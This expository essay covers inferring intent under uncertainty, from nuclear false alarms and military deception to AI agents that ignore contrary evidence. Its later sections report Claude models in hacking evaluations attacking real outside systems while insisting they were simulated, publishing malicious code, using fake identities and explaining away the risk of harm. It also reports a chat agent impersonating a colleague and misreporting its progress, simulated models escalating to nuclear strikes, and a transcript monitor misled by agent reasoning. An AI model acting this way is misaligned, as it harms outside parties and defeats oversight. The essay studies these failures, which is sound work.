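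The participants knew from their instructions that the dots were intelligent aliens, but someone watching a warning screen can't assume that an agent caused the signal. Baker and colleagues suggest a two-level model in which the observer compares intentional with unintentional causes of a movement and, within the intentional ones, compares particular goals. Petrov's main question was at the upper level, whether the warning had an intentional cause, such as an attack, or an unintentional one, such as sunlight.

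The formula also needs a value for every action, and nobody can write these down for a foreign general staff. Some researchers therefore use language models, which are trained on many descriptions of human behaviour. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) approximates $P(a \mid g)$ with a language model's own probabilities. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do for each possible goal, and a second step compares the predictions with what the person did. The person in that work is building a structure with a robot's help and has no reason to mislead it. Using a model's probabilities directly also brings back the problem with sentence probability, because an action may be common in text for reasons unrelated to whether anyone would choose it.

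### Adversaries who want to be misread

An adversary who knows they are being watched can choose actions to influence what the observer concludes. A general planning to cross a river might announce an exercise and keep the bridges hidden until the last night. Because the adversary weighs each action's effect on the observer, innocent-looking behaviour becomes more likely in an attack. If the disguise were perfect, the behaviour would be equally likely whether or not the general planned to attack, so the observer could not use it to tell which was true.

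Barton Whaley, an American scholar who collected historical cases of military deception, thought that disguises were rarely perfect. A deceiver has to hide something real and show something false, and either can leave a detail that does not fit. A dummy tank may have the right outline but leave no tracks. R. V. Jones, the physicist who led British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, stressed that a counterfeit is much easier to detect when examined through several channels at once. To pass that test, a dummy tank that looks right in a photograph would also need an engine's heat and a crew's radio traffic.

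Looking for incongruities can mislead because true accounts contain them too. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964 with a story full of errors and contradictions. CIA officers who took these as proof that he was a plant confined him for more than three years, but the agency later accepted him as genuine. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst who reviewed the case in 1987, argued that the anomalies had other explanations. He also described a different approach, estimating how much true information the KGB would have had to give up to carry out the supposed deception. In terms of inverse planning, the analyst judges whether the KGB could have gained enough from sending a false defector to justify that loss.

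Heuer is better known for the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure he set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the reasonable explanations, compares each with every piece of evidence in a table, and tries to disprove explanations instead of confirming a favourite. For the army at the river, part of the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack disguised as an exercise |
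|---|---|---|
| The army announces an exercise | expected | expected |
| Troops gather at the river | expected | expected |
| The army brings up bridges | unusual | expected |
| Field hospitals receive fresh blood | hard to explain | expected |

An analyst may find the first two rows reassuring or alarming, depending on what they already think, but those rows do not help to choose between the explanations. Heuer also warned against rejecting deception just because there is no evidence of it, since a good deception leaves little. He wanted analysts to search for it systematically before ruling it out.

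The procedure resembles Bayes' rule without numerical probabilities. Tests support it less strongly than its reputation suggests. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested it with 50 intelligence analysts and found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent.

### False alarms that fitted a plan

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) reports that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command aircraft took off. The usual explanation is that a training scenario had got into the live warning system. On 3 June 1980, the computers reported 2,200 missiles. Kimball gives a similar cause for this false alarm, but it is usually attributed to a faulty computer chip.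 He writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling the president to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false.

A check for too few missiles would not have flagged either report. The attack reported in 1979 made strategic sense because people who had studied Soviet strategy wrote it as a training scenario. A good training scenario has the features an expert expects in a real attack, and so would a competent spoofer's signal. NORAD discovered the error by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

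On 25 January 1995, a single Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar to be the first phase of an American attack. Kimball notes that President Boris Yeltsin reported activating his mobile nuclear command system. One missile is even fewer than five, but it fitted a plan Russian officers had studied, in which a submarine fires one missile to explode at high altitude and blind the radars before the main strike. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

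Knowing more about strategy made this false report more believable. Someone who knew only Petrov's maxim would have dismissed the rocket, correctly but for a poor reason. But if the rocket had been part of the blinding plan, many more missiles would have followed, so that explanation became less likely with every minute in which none appeared.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that another officer, or an AI system, might have taken the five missiles reported in 1983 for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. A small number of missiles is good evidence against an attack only if the observer has considered attack plans that begin with a few missiles and found them improbable.

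### Attacks that made no sense to the victim

The opposite mistake is to dismiss warnings of a real attack because the enemy would be foolish to launch it. In the spring of 1941, Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade. He thought Hitler would avoid fighting on two fronts while Britain was undefeated, and would make demands before attacking. German deception encouraged both ideas. He also suspected that Britain was warning him to draw him into the war. Britain did have that motive, but its warnings were correct.

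In 1973 Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory, widely known inside the organisation as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. In early October, Israeli intelligence saw troops and bridging equipment gathering at the Suez Canal and learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving. Egypt said it was holding an exercise. Israeli intelligence still rated war as unlikely until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

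The theory was reasonable if Egypt's goal was to reconquer the whole of Sinai. But President Anwar Sadat only wanted to cross the canal, hold a strip of land under the protection of his anti-aircraft missiles, and force negotiations. Egypt could do this without the weapons that Israel was waiting for it to acquire. The Israeli analysts misjudged $U_g(a)$, the value of the attack to Egypt, because they assumed the wrong goal $g$.

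A long run of correct predictions doesn't show that a model of an adversary is right. Israel mobilised some of its forces in the spring of 1973 after similar signs, and no attack came, which made the intelligence officers who had doubted the danger look wise. But the right theory and the wrong one both predicted peace on most days, and differed only when Sadat was ready to attack.

Before rejecting a report because no sensible enemy would act as it describes, an analyst can ask what the enemy would have to want or believe for the action to be sensible. The answer may be a limited goal, as in Egypt's case, or a false belief, such as Hitler's expectation that the Soviet Union would collapse within months. Lowering $\beta$ also helps, because it allows for enemies who make mistakes. Neither precaution helps if the analyst's prior probability of war is practically zero. With prior odds of 1 to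 99, by contrast, two independent signs as strong as the bridges in the earlier example would raise the odds of an attack to 64 to 99.

In November 1983, NATO forces placed dummy warheads on aircraft during an exercise called Able Archer. According to Brookings, Soviet intelligence could not tell that the warheads were dummies, and Soviet forces prepared real ones. American officers knew that their own exercise was harmless, so the Soviet response could easily have looked to them like preparation for an attack. Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, realised that the Soviet side was reacting to what it had seen and recommended that American forces not respond in kind. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

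### An adviser with no information of its own

If a government used an AI system to assess warnings, the people receiving its advice would have to judge whether to believe it. One survey experiment tested this with 113 people and two older OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). Each participant went through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they saw 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, and decided within 105 seconds whether to strike first. Some participants also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from a military AI system.

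In the last crisis, the indicators suggested a low risk of attack, but the adviser put the chance at 67 per cent and recommended a strike. The table shows how often each group launched.

| Participants | No adviser | Adviser that had been reliable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 40% |

The samples were small. Each model answered ten times per condition, so GPT-4's 40 per cent represents four launches. About 3 of 34 human participants launched in one group and about 11 of 35 in another. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and they were answering a survey without the pressure of a real crisis. In a third group, whose adviser had made an obvious mistake in an earlier round, only 9.1 per cent launched.

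Some trust in an adviser with a good record is reasonable, but this adviser based its assessment only on the 25 indicators that participants could also see, so the assessment was not independent evidence. A high figure should have prompted participants to recheck the indicators, which gave little reason for alarm. The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so the results do not show whether people deferred because the adviser was a machine or would have deferred to any apparent expert.

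GPT-3.5's explanations were also unreliable. In five of its nine launches, it wrote that the indicators looked dangerous and did not mention the adviser, although it had never launched when given the same indicators alone. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with current models.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action in written scenarios. Some versions of the crisis scenarios kept the same events but added a sentence calling the situation a threat to the country's survival, typically as the view of analysts, and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. With these sentences added, three models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons more often, by 8.3, 4.2 and 4.1 percentage points, while the other five showed no significant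 change. The two sentences always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

The benchmark does not test whether a model would doubt a warning, because its scenarios present events as facts and, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, its fixed answers do not include asking for more information. Models asked the same question about a crisis five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases, so one cautious answer is weak evidence that the next will be cautious.

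### How language models read an opponent

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. All three models have since been superseded. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to strategic nuclear war, and Payne gave each one a value from −95 to 1,000, which the models could not see.

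The predictions can be compared with what the opponents did:

| Model making the prediction | Average error | Average amount by which it underestimated the opponent | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

A negative figure in the third column means that the model usually expected more aggression than it met. Payne calls the predictions generally accurate, but the scale makes this hard to judge. All the conventional military options lie between 40 and 100, so a model that is off by 85 could confuse a military exercise with a nuclear threat. The same error is less than one step between most of the higher nuclear options. The figures would be easier to interpret if they were compared with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

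The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 had often shown restraint, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline when it was about to lose. In one of these games, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation because it expected GPT-5.2 to be deterred by Gemini's nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which a random accident in the simulation then escalated to full nuclear war. As in 1973, the prediction relied on the opponent's past restraint and on the view that an attack would be irrational. It gave too little weight to the deadline, which meant that GPT-5.2 would lose if it held back.

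Models also took advantage of such expectations. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) quotes Claude reasoning that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. An observer who inferred such a player's intentions from its past actions would be relying on evidence the player had partly arranged.

Accidents in the simulation tested whether models could distinguish unintended escalations from deliberate ones. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and it informed only that model of the change. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider revealing their accidents, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

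Payne reports that opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. He supports the point with quotations but does not count how often opponents made this mistake.

The quotations could also reflect reasonable inference rather than bias. After one of Claude's accidents, Gemini noted that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 0.2 per cent, so it was reasonable to conclude that most of these escalations were deliberate. Across the tournament, Claude exceeded its announcements in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions at the middle and upper levels, far more often than accidents could explain. GPT-5.2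 rarely exceeded its announcements, so an accident would have been a more credible explanation for a sudden escalation by that model. To measure the bias, a researcher would have to compare how a model interprets accidental and deliberate escalations by the same opponent.

In one scenario, the models read that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Playing against Gemini, Claude pointed out that it had only moderate confidence in the intelligence, which had significant gaps, and that acting on flawed information could cause the war it wanted to prevent. Its instructions did contradict each other, because the scenario described the intelligence as highly reliable and the profile of Claude's country did not. Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions and eventually won.

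Gemini, playing the same scenario against GPT-5.2, launched a full nuclear attack on the fourth turn. It had more evidence than the original warning, because GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three times in a row while gradually increasing its use of nuclear weapons. Gemini was also partly following the instructions, since according to the scenario, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. But both players received the same text, so each began the game warned that the other was about to attack, and Gemini's strike made the warning given to GPT-5.2 come true.

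## Agents that see contrary evidence and carry on

In Payne's simulated crises, Claude doubted the intelligence it received and held its forces back. AI systems often doubt their inputs but act on them anyway, and sometimes they act without doubting them at all. This matters most for agents, which pursue a task through a series of actions and read the result of each one.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received contained the evidence of its mistake.

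Contrary evidence corrects an agent only if the model receives it, interprets it correctly, and changes course. A failed task doesn't show which of these steps went wrong, so researchers have to examine what the agent received and wrote during the task.

### A solution left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted the complete solution to a task where the agent would come across it. They used three standard sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle things like e-mail and calendars, they added a command whose help text stated that it returned the complete solution.

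The table gives the range for three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The agents' written reasoning gives little evidence that they suspected a trap or thought that using the solution would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify the reasoning of two of the models in runs where the agent saw the solution but did not use it. They found no cases of suspicion, and a stated preference for the agent's own approach in at most 5 per cent of runs. In more than 96 per cent of these runs on SWE-Bench, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. Written reasoning is an incomplete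 record, so an agent could have rejected the solution without saying so. However, agents that reasoned for longer used the solution more, which would be odd if they were rejecting it after careful thought.

A more explicit file name made little difference either. On SWE-Bench, agents used a file named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST" in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for one named "SOLUTION". But when instructed to run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95 per cent of runs.

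Several conditions affected how often agents used what they saw:

- **Reasoning effort.** With low effort, gpt-oss-120b used 18 per cent of the Terminal-Bench solutions it saw, and with high effort 46 per cent. On AppWorld, it used almost none at any level.
- **Tools.** Giving agents a dedicated file editor on SWE-Bench reduced their use of the solution in all four comparisons. In one of them it fell from 17 to 11 per cent of runs, although the agent completed more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around.
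- **Training.** A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved more of them at the first attempt than one trained on a broader range of command-line tasks (44 against 35 per cent), but used the planted solution less often (3.7 against 6.3 per cent).

Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that agents ignore most solutions even under the best conditions holds for gpt-oss-120b, but the other two models used about 63 per cent of the solutions they saw on Terminal-Bench. Ignoring a planted solution also differs from ignoring a contradiction, because an agent can still do the task properly without the solution but usually can't if it ignores a sign that it is wrong.

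### Contradictions in failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked for contradictions in 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents, taken from two public collections. In 68 of them (72 per cent), evidence from before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief or action. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 19, they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified. In 41 runs, about twice as many, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it.

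An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and some kind of response followed in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form.

The study included only failed runs, so it left out any agent that noticed a contradiction, corrected itself and succeeded. The figure of 7 out of 68 therefore greatly understates how often agents respond to contrary evidence. Claude did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely human annotators would agree with it. The study still shows that many failing agents already had the information they needed.

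### Real systems taken for an exercise

The most detailed evidence comes from four incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs these tests by asking the models to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. In some of the tests, it told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic published its assessment in September 2026 and examined three of the incidents in depth.

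In the worst of these, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run (the text returned after an action) to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly labelled an output as real only three times, after about 1 per cent of its actions. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

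This comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The original model had been told that it was in a simulation, so it had a good reason to start out believing it, and the copies had not. But that belief should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and it barely changed over almost 1,900 actions.

Mythos 5 kept believing it was in an exercise by assuming that the simulation was larger. Most of what it found would be very unlikely in an ordinary exercise, which contains a few invented machines. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could be evidence against it. But that explanation has a low prior probability, because hardly anyone would build such a copy for a single exercise. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that the simulated internet was "very elaborate", but it treated this as a fact about the exercise rather than a reason to doubt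 that it was in one.

Mythos 5's picture of the world was also out of date. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model took the calendar date, which was in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. So it was checking whether its environment was plausible, but it rejected a correct date.

### Doubt that changed nothing

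Anthropic then tested whether better evidence would have changed the model's behaviour. It restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, and edited the preceding output to make it look more real or more fake. With more realistic evidence, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model usually read the evidence correctly, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays in every condition.

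A more explicit message worked better. When Mythos 5 was told, in one added line, that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never continued by the original route. In 22 per cent of these replays, it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The decision did not require certainty. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth $B$ if the target is simulated, and that attacking it does harm $H$ if it is real. If $p$ is the probability that it is real, going ahead is worthwhile only if

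$$(1-p)B > pH, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, an agent should stop when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1 per cent. At one point in a replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less". It should have stopped even at 1 per cent. Across the cases in which the model admitted some chance of real harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 per cent.

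The other two models went wrong in other ways:

| Model | What it concluded | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The target is simulated | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | The internet is a replica, after testing it | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | An operator's note prohibiting access |

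The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, did at least test its connection at length. Some results, such as implausibly fast replies, did point to a simulation. Yet the model labelled only 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that judged them one at a time labelled 66 per cent that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

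When asked, Opus 4.7 agreed in 89 per cent of replies that it was dealing with a real company, but in 75 per cent it also claimed to have permission, apparently because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. Adding a record of the company's history therefore made little difference. The model continued to interact with the company's site in 67 per cent of replays with the record and 69 per cent of those without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining interaction was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. When asked who exactly had given permission, Opus 4.7 always conceded that nobody had.

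### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July 2026. At the time, it attributed them to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It judged them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped.

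The September assessment withdrew that explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote, and it now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The encouraging case also looked weaker, because when Anthropic replayed the internal model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

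The withdrawal is well founded, but the methods behind the new account also have limits. Answers changed with the wording of the question: Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of replies normally, and in 27 per cent when told that the question was a private note. Replays start from a transcript that already contains the model's misconduct, which may encourage more of it. Other AI models did most of the grading. Anthropic also used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. For 19 per cent of the actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools produced text describing those surroundings as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result only as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

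The replays in which behaviour did not change are stronger evidence because they compare what the model did under different conditions and do not rely on what it said about itself. However, they come from only two moments in a single run.

Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. METR later published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate and less extensive review based only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the September findings.

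### How newer models behaved

Anthropic gave the same situations to two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. At the decisive point in the Mythos 5 run, Opus 5 always declined to take the next step and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for Mythos 5. But at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always carried on.

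Anthropic also built a new simulated exercise that models could complete only by going beyond the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. The program running the exercise tried to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary task. The difference between the models is more informative than any single rate.

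### Mistaking reality for a test

People who evaluate AI models usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended deeper investigation of this ability. In these incidents, models instead treated real organisations as part of a training exercise. The reverse happened in 1979, when NORAD's computers presented a training scenario as a real attack.

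Mistaking reality for a test is a much more serious error than the reverse, because the agent may drop its caution when caution is needed. An agent that mistakes a test for reality may be too cautious and fail the test.

How often models make the second error depends on how obvious the evidence is. Anthropic paused each of the three runs just before a harmful step and asked nine models whether the systems were real. Nearly every model answered correctly almost every time for the run in which Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website. For the other two runs, Mythos 5.1 did best, answering correctly about 65 and 79 per cent of the time, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scored between 0 and 22 per cent. Most of the models were judging another model's actions, and might have judged their own differently.

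A simulated test cannot measure this error directly, because a model that calls the test a simulation is right. In Anthropic's new exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly written that the environment was fake. They may have behaved well in a real environment, but in the incidents, Mythos 5 and the internal research model also wrote that their surroundings were simulated, and they were wrong. "This is only a simulation" is a sound reason rather than an excuse only if a model can reliably tell, and Anthropic doubts that models can. It is therefore worried that a model would consider aggressive actions acceptable even in a simulation.

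### Why they carry on

**Commitment to a task** explains the timing well. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of replies. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, although the model was still collecting evidence that the systems were real.

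The same tendency appeared when Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named targets were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45 per cent after two turns and 40 per cent after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, but it could also be that any instruction loses influence as more text follows it. Replacing the model's own actions with the same amount of unrelated text would help to separate the two explanations.

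Models also seem more likely to carry on when they have no way to stop. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command did not work.

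Engländer and colleagues favour **training on orderly environments** as the explanation. They suggest that the example runs used for training nearly always show tools returning what the expert expected, so a model learns to look for particular information and not to notice anything else. Their comparison of narrow and broad training fits this explanation. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) also fits it. The paper tested five models in a grid game with hidden rules, misread squares and conditions that changed partway through. GPT-5.2 completed 48 per cent of games on the smallest grid and 26 per cent on the largest. Some models committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules and failed to adjust after a change. Moves could also fail and looking around used energy, so the scores do not isolate this weakness.

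Anthropic similarly argues that because many of its training environments are simulations, a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was not real. Anthropic found no single root cause, but such behaviour became rarer as training went on, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded it.

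**Deference to the prompt** must have played some part in the incidents, since Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but it cannot explain everything. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos 5 and other models with internet access switched on deliberately, not through a configuration error. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of the tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these actions affected real people and organisations, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code. Deference also does not explain why agents ignored a planted solution that their instructions did not tell them to avoid, though it may contribute when a user's question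 contains a false premise.

These explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different repair. If a model has too much momentum, interrupting it should help. If it learned from environments without surprises, its training has to change. If it relies on a false statement in the prompt, prompt writers need to check what they write, as Anthropic should have checked the connection.

### What has been tried

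Prompts help somewhat. In the planted-solution study, telling gpt-oss-120b to explore and to investigate every file it found raised the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used the solution from 23 to 37 per cent. Adding a message when the solution first appeared, asking whether anything the agent had seen might be relevant, raised this to 53 per cent. The researchers knew when to send that message because they had planted the file. An operator would have to send it after every step or have some other way of knowing which observation mattered.

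Attempts to train the habit have had mixed results. Engländer and colleagues tried three methods: selecting examples in which the agent explored first, removing and restoring files mid-task, and inserting misleading turns it had to recover from. None increased use of the solution. Anthropic had more success with tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained a copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 with more of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had left its early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake.

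These training results differ partly because the goals were different. Anthropic taught its model to stop when it meets an obstacle, which is easy to reward, whereas Engländer and colleagues wanted agents to notice something nobody had told them to look for.

Another possible remedy is to have a fresh copy of the model judge the evidence, since copies without the history read it much better. So far this finding only helps diagnose the problem, and the remedy has not been tested. A developer would also need to know how often a fresh copy mistakes the output of a genuine simulation for a real system, because a judge that called everything real would have scored even higher than 79 per cent. Judging outputs one at a time may also leave out necessary context. A fresh copy would have seen at once that Opus 4.7's target was a real company, but Opus 4.7 already knew that. To judge whether the attack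 was permitted, the fresh copy would also have needed to read the instructions.

Clearing the history is not enough either, because the summary that replaces it can preserve the mistake. The system compressed the conversation twice during the Mythos 5 run. The model's acknowledgement of real-world effects fell almost to zero after the first compression and jumped to about 40 per cent after the second. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of the others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have made the same mistake again.

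They estimated from the records that an independent reviewer that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs, more than any other safeguard they considered. Nobody reran the agents with a reviewer to test this. Anthropic's results show how such a reviewer can lose its independence. One of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. It had read the agent's reasoning and accepted that everything was simulated, much as many people in the launch experiment accepted an AI adviser's figure over the indicators in front of them. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

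Hiding the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because the model eventually wrote that it had done harm. Its actions and their results alone looked like an ordinary exercise.

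## When the surprising report is true

More suspicion might have stopped those agents. But a system that is quicker to doubt its inputs also doubts more true ones, and in most settings nearly all inputs are true.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of false readings and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of genuine ones, and one reading in 100,000 is false. Out of 10 million readings, 100 are false. The detector flags 99 of them, along with about 10,000 genuine readings. About 99 per cent of its alarms are therefore wrong, even though it classifies about 99.9 per cent of all readings correctly.

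A second check with the same error rates can then examine the flagged readings. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the second clears all but 10 of the 10,000 genuine readings and confirms 98 of the 99 false ones, so about 91 per cent of the remaining alarms are right. But if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 of them remain, and 98 per cent of all remaining alarms are still wrong.

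The same arithmetic affects programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested several of them on a collection in which more than half of the references were bad. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, caught 91 per cent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the genuine ones. If one reference in 100 were bad, about 94 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A paper with 40 genuine references would receive about six false flags.

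### What each mistake costs

Whether to act on such an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a report is false, $C_{fa}$ the cost of doubting a true report, and $C_{miss}$ the cost of accepting a false one. Rejecting the report costs $(1-p)C_{fa}$ on average, and accepting it costs $pC_{miss}$. Rejecting is therefore better if

$$p > \frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa} + C_{miss}}$$

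After an alarm from the first detector above, $p$ is only about 1 per cent. Rejecting the reading still makes sense if accepting a false one would do more than about 100 times as much harm as doubting a true one. A pharmacist who calls the doctor about every odd dose reasons this way, because the call takes two minutes and a wrong dose can kill.

The table applies the rule to a missile warning and a satellite position, with invented costs.

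| Decision | Cost of doubting a true report | Cost of accepting a false one | Reject if the probability that it is false exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch missiles on a warning | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Tell the leadership of a possible attack | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Steer by a satellite position near rocks, with radar as a backup | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Steer by it in the open sea | 1 | 1 | 50% |

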